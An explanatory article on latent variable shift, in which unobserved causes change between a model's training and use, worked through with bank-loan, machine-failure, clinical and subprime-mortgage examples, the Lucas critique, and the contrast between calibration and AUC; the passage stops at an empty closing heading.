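# Latent variable shift: when the hidden drivers of outcomes change and a model cannot observe the change

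## What a predictive model learns when a cause is not recorded

Latent variable shift occurs when an unobserved cause of outcomes changes between a predictive model's training and its use. Statisticians call a quantity latent when it influences the data without appearing in them. Latent variable shift is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is difficult to deal with because the records can look ordinary even when the right prediction for a given record has changed.

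Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a borrower will default within two years. This outcome is written Y, and once it is known for a given loan, it is also that loan's label. The model's inputs, written X, are the income, credit score and requested amount recorded for each application, and x is one particular set of their values. Applications come through brokers, some of whom check the stated income against payslips while others copy it from the form, and nobody records whether it was checked. Loans with unchecked incomes default more often because some applicants overstate what they earn. Whether the income was checked is therefore a hidden variable, U, because it affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs.

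### An average over what the model cannot observe

Take all the applicants with one identical set of inputs, and some invented figures. Where a broker checked the income, 4% of them default. Where no one did, 20% default. Brokers check three applications in four. A model that learns from the inputs alone has no way to tell the two sorts of loan apart, so it learns the pooled rate, 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. In general,

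P(Y | x) = Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) P(u | x)

The sum runs over the possible values u of the hidden variable. The first factor is the chance of the outcome given both the inputs and the hidden value. The second is the share of cases with inputs x that have that hidden value. Records of X and Y allow an estimate of the left-hand side only, and many different pairs of factors on the right would give the same 8%. (A world in which the check makes no difference and everyone defaults at 8% is one of them.)

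The learning method is not at fault, because 8% is the best prediction available from X alone, and it will be accurate over many loans from the same mixture. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, treats averaging out a factor that nobody ever observes as a routine and necessary step. But the 8% depends on the proportions of a particular mixture of loans, which the model cannot observe.

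Averaging can even reverse a relationship. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated data from several environments (separate sites, periods or populations) that differed in the average value of a hidden variable. The outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a linear regression fitted to the pooled data without the hidden variable had a negative slope.

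Now write P for probabilities in the source, the data on which the bank trained its model, and Q for probabilities in the target, the data the model meets in use. If the default rates within each group stay put and only the mixture changes, the correct prediction moves by

Q(Y | x) − P(Y | x) = Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) [Q(u | x) − P(u | x)]

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, use this expression for the error of a model carried over unchanged. With two groups, it reduces to the gap between the groups times the change in one group's share. Suppose brokers begin to skip the check on three applications in four, which raises the share of unchecked loans by 50 percentage points. The gap between the two groups' default rates is 16 points, so the true default rate at these inputs rises by 8 points to 16%, while the model still predicts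 8%.

The product also shows that a hidden change is harmless if the hidden variable makes no difference once the inputs are known, or if the inputs reveal its value. For example, if every application with inputs x comes from a broker who always checks, an increase in careless brokers elsewhere does not change the right answer at x. Storkey similarly observes that when data come from several sources, the more easily the inputs separate the sources, the less need there is to model a change in their proportions.

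Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, produced the effect with census records. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, but withheld each person's level of education. Accuracy was 70% on West Virginians outside the training data and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When they added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An analyst who saw the same nine-point drop without knowing which variable was missing would have to guess at the cause.

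### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual types of distribution shift are defined only in terms of inputs and outcomes. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the chance of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Label shift is a change in the distribution of outcomes, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X).

Papers use these terms differently. Reddy and colleagues apply "covariate shift" to any change in P(X), whether or not anything else changes. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call a change in P(Y|X) "real concept drift" or "distributional shift". The stricter definitions are more useful for prediction because they specify what stays the same as well as what changes. But *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that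 even under the strict definition of concept shift, comparing P(Y|X) between source and target is ill-defined where their inputs do not overlap. If applicants of a certain kind appear only in the target, there is no old default rate to compare with the new one.

A change in a hidden variable can produce any of these shifts, depending on where the variable enters the causal chain. Suppose the bank runs a radio campaign that draws in younger applicants but doesn't affect whether an applicant with given inputs repays. The campaign is a hidden variable that affects X, and X affects Y, so this is covariate shift and the old P(Y|X) remains correct. Label shift requires the outcome to produce the inputs. For example, an outbreak makes flu more common but leaves flu patients' symptoms much the same. A doctor should now assign a higher probability of flu to a patient with the same fever, so P(Y|X)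 has changed too, and label shift and concept shift can describe the same event.

The hidden variable often affects both the inputs and the outcome. When it shifts, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) may all change, and if they do, neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds. Hidden rules can have a similar effect. Reddy and colleagues mention models that predict which households receive food stamps in the US, where each state has its own eligibility rules. The same household can qualify in one state but not in another, so a model given only household attributes has to average over the rules.

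Concept shift seems to be common in data of this kind. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines shifts between places and periods in five tabular datasets, drawn from the US census and from traffic records. It uses the method of Cai and colleagues, which compares errors on inputs common to source and target to separate the loss due to changed inputs from the loss due to a changed P(Y|X). Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 source-target pairs, and a changed P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of them (the paper's introduction gives 80%). Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing inputs cause this, such as economic and political conditions that differ from place to place. They expect less of it in image and text classification, where the input usually contains most of what determines the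 label. The conjecture is plausible, and the education experiment shows that a missing input can have this effect, but the study measured changes in P(Y|X) and did not identify any hidden variables.

### More of one group, or a new mechanism

Two different events could have raised the bank's default rate from 8% to 16%. In one, brokers skip more checks, while checked and unchecked loans each default as often as before. Only the proportion of loans in each group has changed. In the other, brokers skip no more checks than before, but a regulator redefines default as 30 days of missed payments instead of 90. The rate then rises in both groups, because the mechanism that determines the outcome has changed.

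| At one fixed set of inputs | Training | Prevalence changes | Mechanism changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of loans with no income check | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Default rate, income checked | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Default rate, income not checked | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Overall default rate | 8% | 16% | 16% |

The bank can compute only the bottom row, which is the same for both events, but the events need different remedies. If the bank had recorded the income check and used it as an input, its model would have stayed accurate after the first event, because 4% and 20% are still the correct predictions for the two groups. Even with that input, the model would be wrong about both groups under the new definition of default.

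Barboza and colleagues make the same distinction with medical examples. Patients with severe disease are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes over time and nobody records severity, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before. By contrast, when patients develop resistance to a drug, the effect of the dose itself changes. They prove that this second kind of change alters P(Y|X) but not P(X), provided that none of the recorded inputs is an effect of the outcome. They also warn that when the confounder, the common cause of treatment and recovery, is unobserved, observational data alone cannot establish that the underlying effect stayed the same.

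A change of mechanism can always be written as a change of prevalence if U also names the regime, meaning a period or place in which the hidden variable keeps one value or one distribution. In the bank's case, U then has four values, for checked and unchecked loans under the old and the new definition, and the rates of 4%, 20%, 12% and 28% form a single table that never changes. Only the share of loans under the new definition changes, from zero to 100%. This description works well for gradual transitions. If some branches adopt the new definition before others, the share passes through the values in between. Barboza and colleagues similarly define gradual drift as a period in which the old and new processes each generate part of the data.

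The rewriting comes at a price. Anyone can go on adding values to U until behaviour within each value is constant, so "only the prevalence changed" becomes true by construction and tells the bank nothing. It becomes informative when the training data contain every hidden value that will matter later. The arithmetic makes this plain. If the distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group stays fixed, Bayes' rule gives the new mixture as

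Q(u | x) ∝ P(u | x) Q(u) / P(u)

where the symbol ∝ means that the shares still need rescaling to add up to one. For a regime that never occurred in training, P(u) is zero and the ratio does not exist. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore assume that every group present in the target also occurs in the source. If the bank's archive includes some years under the 30-day definition, those loans carry information about the higher default rates. If it doesn't, the figures of 12% and 28% are nowhere in the data, and no reweighting of old loans will recover them. A season that comes round again and a law without precedent fit the same notation, but only the season has left examples to learn from.

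### Earlier names for the idea

Economists recognized a version of this problem early. According to the Lucas critique, relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another because people adjust to the policy. In machine learning, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) studied programs that learn from a continuing stream of examples, and used the term "hidden context" for the unrecorded circumstances on which the right answer depends. One of its examples was a system for spreading work across a cluster of computers. The system could observe only the lengths of various queues, but the mix of jobs in them determined whether a machine was overloaded.

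Storkey later described "mixture component shift", in which data come from several unidentified sources whose proportions vary. The "latent subgroup shift" of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues is similar but adds recorded variables that make a correction possible under certain conditions. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) still relies on the central assumption that, for a given value of U, everything recorded has the same distribution in source and target.

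### Why a held-out score is no guide

Developers normally test how well a model predicts outcomes in held-out data, a random part of the records set aside before training. This can show that a model has memorised its examples, but not that its predictions depend on the hidden mixture, because a random sample of the same records contains the same mixture, apart from chance variation. In the example, one held-out loan in four went unchecked, as in training, so about 8% of the loans with the given inputs default and the model's prediction looks excellent.

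Two banks can have identical records even if the brokers of one will stop checking incomes next year and the brokers of the other will not. Both banks have the same training set, held-out set and score, so the score cannot show which of them is in trouble. Ten times as many records from the same period would only make the estimate of 8% more precise. A held-out set from a later year or another region is a better test, though it covers only the hidden changes between the two sets of data.

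Held-out scores can also be a weak guide for choosing between models. Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms in 200 configurations each and compared accuracy on the source data with accuracy on the target data. When they created an artificial covariate shift by training mostly on younger Californians and testing mostly on older ones, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy. When they trained income models in California and tested them in Puerto Rico, source accuracy explained only 19%, and a changed P(Y|X) accounted for 89% of the drop in performance. A changed P(Y|X) does not always weaken the relationship this much. For models trained on taxi data from New York and tested on data from Bogotá, it accounted for the whole drop, but source accuracy still explained about half of the variation.

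## How the right answer can change while the inputs look the same

Whether a hidden change shows up in a model's inputs depends on what the hidden variable affects. A causal graph shows these effects as arrows, each pointing from one variable to another that it influences. Four graphs cover the main cases for a hidden variable U, recorded inputs X and an outcome Y. The first is the only one in which the distribution of inputs is certain to stay the same when the right prediction changes.

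### Four causal graphs

Start with a hidden variable that affects the outcome and nothing else. A hospital adopts a better drug for every patient with a certain disease. Fewer patients die, but those who arrive are as old and as ill as before. Here U is independent of X, so the mixture of hidden values is the same at every x, and the average over them simplifies to

P(Y | x) = Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) P(u)

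A change in P(u) can alter this average wherever U affects the outcome, even though P(X) stays the same. P(Y) usually changes. P(X|Y) usually changes too, because the patients who die are now a different selection of those who arrived.

In the second graph, U affects the outcome only through the inputs. An unrecorded heatwave makes machines run hotter, and hotter machines fail more often. More machines fail, but a machine at 80 degrees is as likely to fail as before. P(X) changes, and usually so do P(Y) and P(X|Y), but P(Y|X) stays the same. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that is calibrated at every value of the inputs therefore stays calibrated after this shift, as long as the target contains no inputs that the source lacked. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024)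 proves this. If the model is wrong at some inputs, its average error can still change as those inputs become more or less common.

In the third graph, U affects the outcome and the outcome produces the inputs, as in the earlier example of a flu outbreak. P(X|Y) stays fixed while P(Y), P(X) and P(Y|X) all change. If the outbreak raises the share of a clinic's patients who have flu from 10% to 30%, then by Bayes' rule every patient's odds of flu rise by the same factor, (30/70) / (10/90), or about 3.9. Symptoms that used to indicate a 20% chance of flu now indicate a 49% chance.

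In this graph, a change in how common the outcome is must also change the distribution of the inputs, if the outcome has two values and the inputs carry any information about it. For example, when more patients have flu, more have a fever. But the change in the inputs can be very small. When a disease goes from 0.1% to 0.2% of patients, every patient's odds of having it double, yet no combination of symptoms can become more common by more than 0.1 percentage points.

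In the fourth graph, U affects both the inputs and the outcome. Smoking, for example, stains the fingers and causes lung cancer. If people smoke less, stained fingers and cancer both become rarer, and the risk among people with clean fingers also falls because fewer of them smoke. All four distributions can change. The relationship between X and Y stays fixed within each hidden group, but Reddy and colleagues point out that this doesn't help someone who cannot observe the groups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that correcting for label shift still leaves an error, because the correction adjusts for the new frequency of outcomes but not for the new frequency of the hidden groups.

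| What U affects | Inputs, P(X) | Outcomes, P(Y) | Y given X | X given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Y | Fixed | Usually moves | Moves | Usually moves |
| X, which affects Y | Moves | Usually moves | Fixed | Usually moves |
| Y, which affects X | Moves | Moves | Moves | Fixed |
| Both X and Y | Moves | Usually moves | Usually moves | Usually moves |

(In the last two rows, P(X) could stay put by coincidence, if three or more outcomes or hidden groups changed in proportions that happened to cancel out.)

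Barboza and colleagues checked this pattern in simulated data streams, where they could change one part of the causal graph at a time. When they altered the mechanism that produced the outcome, the relationship between inputs and outcome shifted, but their measure of change in the inputs stayed the same. When they altered a common cause, the inputs changed in much the same way as when they altered something further up the chain and left the outcome's mechanism alone. So whether the inputs change is a poor guide to whether the predictions are still right. In one of their three graphs, accuracy barely fell even when the outcome's mechanism changed. The inputs in that graph included effects of the outcome, and a model can infer the outcome from its effects, whatever caused it.

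### A change of lubricant

The first graph is the worst case for anyone who only observes the inputs. For example, a factory has a model that predicts which machines will fail within a year. Its only input is a sensor reading, which is low on half of the machines and high on the other half. Each machine runs on one of two lubricants, a or b, and nobody records which. The choice of lubricant has nothing to do with the reading.

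At first, 10% of the machines run on lubricant b. Then the supplier changes its stock and the share rises to 80%.

| | Low reading | High reading | All machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of machines | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Failure rate with lubricant a | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Failure rate with lubricant b | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| True risk with 10% on b | 2.8% | 13% | 7.9% |
| True risk with 80% on b | 8.4% | 34% | 21.2% |

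The model learned from the period when 10% of machines were on b, so it predicts a failure risk of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028 at a low reading and 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13 at a high reading. These predictions were correct before the change. After it, the true risks are 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.084 and 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34. Among 1,000 machines, the expected number of failures rises from 79 to 212.

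The sensors still give a low reading for 500 machines and a high reading for 500, so the model receives the same inputs as before and returns the same predictions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) observes that no function of the inputs alone can detect this kind of change, so an alarm based only on the sensor readings could not catch it.

### The ranking holds and the probabilities fail

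Suppose the factory does collect outcomes and uses them to evaluate its model. The result depends heavily on the measure it chooses. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which medical papers also call the c-statistic. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (Van Dalen, 2026) defines the AUC as the chance that a random person with the event has a higher score than a random person without it, counting ties as half. Ranking at random gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking perfectly gives 1.

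With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the share of failed machines that had a high reading and the share of surviving machines that had a low one. Before the change, these shares are 0.13 / 0.158 = 82.3% and 0.972 / 1.842 = 52.8%, so the AUC is 0.675. After the change, they are 0.34 / 0.424 = 80.2% and 0.916 / 1.576 = 58.1%, so the AUC is 0.692.

The model's AUC has improved slightly, but the model predicts an average risk of 7.9% when the true figure is 21.2%, so failures are 2.7 times as common as predicted. The AUC doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, and high readings still mean more risk than low ones. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a heart-attack model's predictions are all 20 times too low. Its AUC would be unaffected, but it would predict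 a 2% risk for a patient whose true risk was 40%.

A model can have a low AUC even when its probabilities are correct. The factory's model had an AUC of 0.675 when all its predicted probabilities were correct. Van Dalen simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right and found an AUC of 0.67 when the scores followed a normal distribution, 0.83 when they were spread evenly between zero and one, and 0.93 when most were near zero or one.

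This is also why the second graph, in which P(Y|X) is fixed, tends to produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the lubricants had stayed the same but a heatwave had pushed 90% of the machines to a high reading, and that the heat itself wears them out. Every predicted probability would still be right, but the AUC would fall from 0.675 to 0.544 because the two machines in most pairs would now have the same score.

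According to van Amsterdam, discrimination should vary between settings when a model predicts effects from causes, as prognostic models typically do. Calibration should vary when a model predicts causes from effects, as diagnostic models typically do. In data on 342 cardiovascular models, the change in AUC between the original study and later ones did vary more for prognostic models, with about eight times the variance found for diagnostic models. But the comparison included only 11 diagnostic models, and the data had no usable measure of calibration.

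The lubricant example does not fit that scheme. The factory's model predicts an effect from a cause, yet it loses calibration and keeps its discrimination, which looks like the pattern for diagnosis. The scheme assumes that only the distribution of the cause differs between settings, so it excludes a hidden variable that acts directly on the effect. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that shifts in variables missing from the model may harm calibration. So the AUC did not drop here because of the particular failure rates, and other rates would have given a different result.

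Medical prediction models often keep their discrimination (how well they rank patients by risk) while their calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates) worsens. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By 2011 it overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7, yet its AUC, a measure of discrimination, had varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. The paper also covers models of kidney injury trained on US veterans' hospital records from 2003. Through 2012 their AUC stayed near 0.75, but the logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks all increasingly overestimated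 the risk.

Neither case is as clean as the lubricant example. The heart patients, for example, had become older on average, so the inputs changed too. But the average risk of death predicted by EuroSCORE rose while deaths fell, which suggests that something outside the model had improved. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare are likely candidates.

Treatment probably had a similar effect during the pandemic. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* tested five risk scores on COVID-19 patients in seven Colombian emergency departments. The best, the 4C score, ranked patients acceptably but was poorly calibrated, especially after doctors began using corticosteroids. The score dates from early in the pandemic, before routine steroid treatment and mass vaccination.

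The closest match to the lubricant example is a model that predicts moderate-to-severe thirst after general anaesthesia. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested the model on later patients whose six recorded predictors did not differ significantly from those of the original group. The AUC was 0.88, but the model overestimated the risk on average and its predictions were too extreme. This is weak evidence for a hidden change, because the 152 later patients were too few to rule out real differences in the inputs, and overfitting could also make the predictions too extreme.

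### What happens to a decision rule

Suppose the factory inspects every machine with a predicted failure risk above 15%. That threshold makes sense if an inspection always prevents the failure and costs 15% as much as a failure. Under the old mixture of lubricants, the factory correctly inspects no machines, because even those with a high reading have only a 13% risk.

After the change, the factory should inspect all 500 machines with a high reading, because 34% of them will fail. Although its AUC has gone up, the model still predicts that 13% will fail, so the factory inspects none of them. Inspecting them would have cost as much as 75 failures and prevented 170. The factory therefore loses the equivalent of 95 failures a year for every 1,000 machines.

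A neighbouring factory that always inspects the half of its machines with the highest scores would still choose the right machines, because it uses only the order of the predictions, which is still correct.

A medical example shows how much a threshold depends on calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

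### When the ranking reverses

In another version of the example, the two failure rates for lubricant b are swapped, so that it fails in 40% of machines with a low reading and 10% of those with a high one. This could happen if b thickens in machines that run cool. Everything else stays the same, including the average failure rates of 7.9% before the change and 21.2% after it.

| | Original rates | Rates for b exchanged |
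|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, low and high reading | 2.8% and 13% | 5.8% and 10% |
| True risk after the change | 8.4% and 34% | 32.4% and 10% |
| AUC before and after | 0.675 and 0.692 | 0.572 and 0.332 |
| Annual loss from the 15% rule, in failures per 1,000 machines | 95 | 87 |
| Failures among the half with the highest scores | 170 of 212 | 50 of 212 |

The 15% rule does about equally badly in both versions because it selects no machines in either. Under the original rates, the factory that inspects the top half reaches 170 of the 212 machines that would fail. Under the exchanged rates it reaches only 50, while picking machines at random would reach about 106. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model's ranking is worse than a random one.

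The model is also easier to repair in the version with the original rates. Suppose the factory notices that failures have risen and multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same factor until the average prediction matches the new failure rate. With the original rates, the new predictions are 8.9% and 33.5%, very close to the true 8.4% and 34%. With the exchanged rates, they are 16% and 26%, but the true rates are 32.4% and 10%. The factory would then inspect every machine, which is better than inspecting none, but half of the inspections would go to machines that don't need them.

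Statisticians express this difference with the calibration intercept and slope, which they get by regressing the observed outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia, takes a slope near one with a non-zero intercept to mean that the level of risk has drifted but the model still weighs its inputs correctly. It takes a slope far from one to mean that the weights no longer apply. In the lubricant example, the slope after the change is about 1.05 with the original rates and about −2.5 with the exchanged ones.

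### When a hidden change does no harm

As in the bank's case, the change in risk is the gap in risk between the two groups times the change in their shares. Here that is 8 points × 0.7 = 5.6 points at a low reading and 30 points × 0.7 = 21 points at a high one. If the two lubricants had the same failure rate at each reading, switching between them would not change the risk at any given reading.

Two hidden changes can also cancel each other out. If better maintenance cut all failures by 63% while lubricant b spread, the true risks would be 3.1% and 12.6%. The old predictions of 2.8% and 13% would then be nearly right, but only by luck and only while both changes lasted.

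The effects also have to cancel at each reading, not only on average. If the risk at a low reading rose from 2.8% to 10% and the risk at a high reading fell from 13% to 5.8%, the factory would still have the predicted 79 failures per 1,000 machines, but the model would rank the machines in the wrong order.

Finally, a prediction can be wrong without changing any decision. With the original failure rates, a factory that inspects machines above 10% risk should inspect only those with a high reading, both before and after the change, and the model's predictions lead to that decision throughout. The predictions also lead to the right decisions at any other threshold between 8.4% and 13%, below 2.8%, or above 34%. They lead to wrong decisions only when the threshold is between the old and new risk for a given reading, which is from 2.8% to 8.4% or from 13% to 34%.

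*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) seems to report such a case at two German hospitals. The models predicted delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. Over several years their AUCs did not change significantly, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. To see whether this mattered, the researchers calculated the net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. It did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest, though that doesn't exclude a small loss. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company, and were evaluating their own models.

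Even then, the change is harmless only for that decision. A factory with a 10% threshold would still inspect the right machines, but if it also used the model to order spare parts, it would order enough for 79 failures when 212 would occur.

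## Changes in incentives and working practices

In the lubricant example, a supplier changed its stock for reasons unrelated to the machines. Many other hidden variables describe what people do, such as whether a broker checks an applicant's payslips. People change what they do when they benefit from it, and they rarely tell whoever maintains the model.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), writes such a model as

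yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ contains outside influences such as tax rates, εₜ is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an analyst puts each one's values of x into the function F and keeps θ fixed. Lucas objected that a new policy also changes θ, because θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on expectations that change with policy. Estimating θ more accurately from past data doesn't solve this problem, because even an exact estimate describes behaviour under the old policy.

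One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A supplier who sees the price of their own product rise cannot tell at once whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising. Suppliers therefore produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected:

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. Output was higher in the occasional year when inflation reached 4%, so a regression of output on inflation finds a stable slope. If the government then raises inflation to 4% permanently to increase output, people will come to expect 4% and output will return to normal. Expected inflation is the hidden variable. While it stays constant, its effect is included in the regression's intercept, and nothing in the data shows that it matters. The slope can also change. If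 general prices become more erratic, suppliers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and increase output less in response.

The resulting errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms expected it to last forever, but a temporary credit gives firms a reason to bring projects forward. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and is then absent for five. He roughly calculated that introducing it would increase the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. Realistic delays would make the effect somewhat smaller.

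Lucas accepted that the same models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters often adjusted a model's intercept when its recent errors were all in the same direction, much as the factory could recalibrate its model after a run of unexpected failures. These adjustments keep up with slow changes but do not predict how people will respond to a policy they have never experienced.

### Why lenders stopped asking questions

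Incentives can also change without government action. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) applied the Lucas critique to US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Lenders sold large pools of these loans to investors, a practice known as securitization. The share of new subprime loans sold this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

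Rajan and colleagues distinguish between hard and soft information about a borrower. Hard information, such as a credit score or a tax return, is easy to document and pass on. Soft information is what a loan officer can find out but cannot prove to anyone else, for example that the borrower may soon lose their job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

Their theoretical model has a lender, investors and three types of borrower. The lender sees each applicant's hard information for free and can pay to collect soft information too. Applicants whose hard information is good get a loan at a low interest rate, and those whose hard information is bad get none, so soft information is worth its cost only for the applicants in between. The following figures for 100 such applicants are invented but fit the model's assumptions. Each applicant wants $100, and the lender recovers nothing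 from a borrower who defaults.

| Type of borrower | Number of applicants | Chance of default | Highest interest rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 5% | 10% |
| Fair | 75 | 10% | 15% |
| Weak | 5 | 40% | Any |

Suppose first that the lender keeps its loans, and that soft information reveals each applicant's type. The lender charges strong applicants 10%, charges fair applicants 15% and rejects weak ones, for an expected profit of $352.50 before the cost of collecting the information. Without soft information, the lender does best by offering everyone 15%. The strong applicants go elsewhere, the weak ones accept, and the expected profit falls to $107.50. Soft information is therefore worth up to $2.45 per applicant.

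Now suppose the lender sells its loans. Investors can see a borrower's hard information and interest rate, but not the soft information. If they believed the lender was rejecting weak applicants, they would pay $103.50 for a loan at 15%, the expected repayment from a fair borrower. The lender could then lend $100 to someone it knew to be weak and sell the loan at a profit of $3.50. If it kept that loan, it would expect to lose $31.

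Investors foresee this and pay a price that assumes some of the borrowers are weak. The lender receives the same price for a loan whatever it knows about the borrower, so it has no reason to pay for soft information. Rajan and colleagues prove that full use of soft information is an equilibrium only if the share of loans sold is below a certain threshold, and that reliance on hard information alone is an equilibrium only if the share is above a certain threshold.

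When the lender screens these applicants, 95 of them receive loans and 8.9% of those default. When it stops screening, 80 receive loans and 11.9% default. Adding the interest rate as an input to the default model does not solve the problem, because the default rate among loans at 15% rises from 10% to 11.9%. The applicants are the same people, but the lender has changed which of them it accepts and at what interest rate.

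The theory also predicts that a default model's errors will be largest for borrowers with low credit scores and for those who borrow a large share of the house's value. The default rate of applicants with good hard information should stay the same, because the lender never collected soft information about them.

### How the default model failed

Rajan and colleagues tested these predictions on subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. In 1997, the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value) together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%. Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, and did so faster at low scores, where soft information should matter most. Both results would be expected if loan officers' private judgements were ceasing to affect interest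 rates.

They then fitted a logistic regression to about 267,500 loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average. It predicted default within two years from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation. They applied this model unchanged to loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70%. (The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors that the draft reports.)

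| Year of issue | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Underprediction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model missed more than half of the defaults on loans from 2004 and more than three-quarters of those on loans from 2006. The errors also had the predicted pattern. Among loans from 2006, the error was almost 8 percentage points smaller when the credit score was 70 points higher, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher.

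The inputs changed too. Between 2001 and 2004 the average credit score rose from 611 to 639, which made the loans look safer, but the average loan-to-value ratio and the share of loans with little documentation also rose, which made them look riskier. Monitoring the inputs would probably have triggered an alarm, but it could not have revealed that borrowers with a given score had become worse risks.

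Part of the underprediction may simply reflect the sharp general fall in interest rates after 2000. The model assigns more risk to loans with higher rates, so lower rates would have reduced its predictions even if lenders had gone on screening borrowers as before.

Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the average error to 8.3 points for loans from 2005 and 15.1 points for loans from 2006. The errors were still large because most of the model's data came from earlier conditions. Rajan and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a longer history can make predictions worse.

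Two further tests help to link the errors to soft information. The first compares loans by their documentation. Borrowers with full documentation prove their income and assets, which leaves less for a loan officer to find out. With separate models refitted each year, the average errors were:

| Year of issue | Low documentation | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
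| 2002 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 2003 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2004 | 5.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 2005 | 10.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 2006 | 20.1 points | 9.8 points |

The errors for loans with low and full documentation differ only from 2003, but by 2006 the error for low-documentation loans was twice as large. The two groups came largely from the same areas (they shared 82% of their leading zip codes), so a local slump should have affected both. However, an error of almost 10 points for fully documented loans is a lot to attribute to lost soft information, which suggests that something else also contributed.

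The other test is a placebo test, which looks for the effect in years when the theory predicts none because lenders still sold relatively few loans. Rajan and colleagues used low-documentation loans issued before 1999 to predict defaults on those issued in 1999, and loans issued before 2000 to predict defaults on those issued in 2000. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 points, neither significantly different from zero. So predicting a later year was not enough by itself to make the model break down.

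### House prices and other explanations

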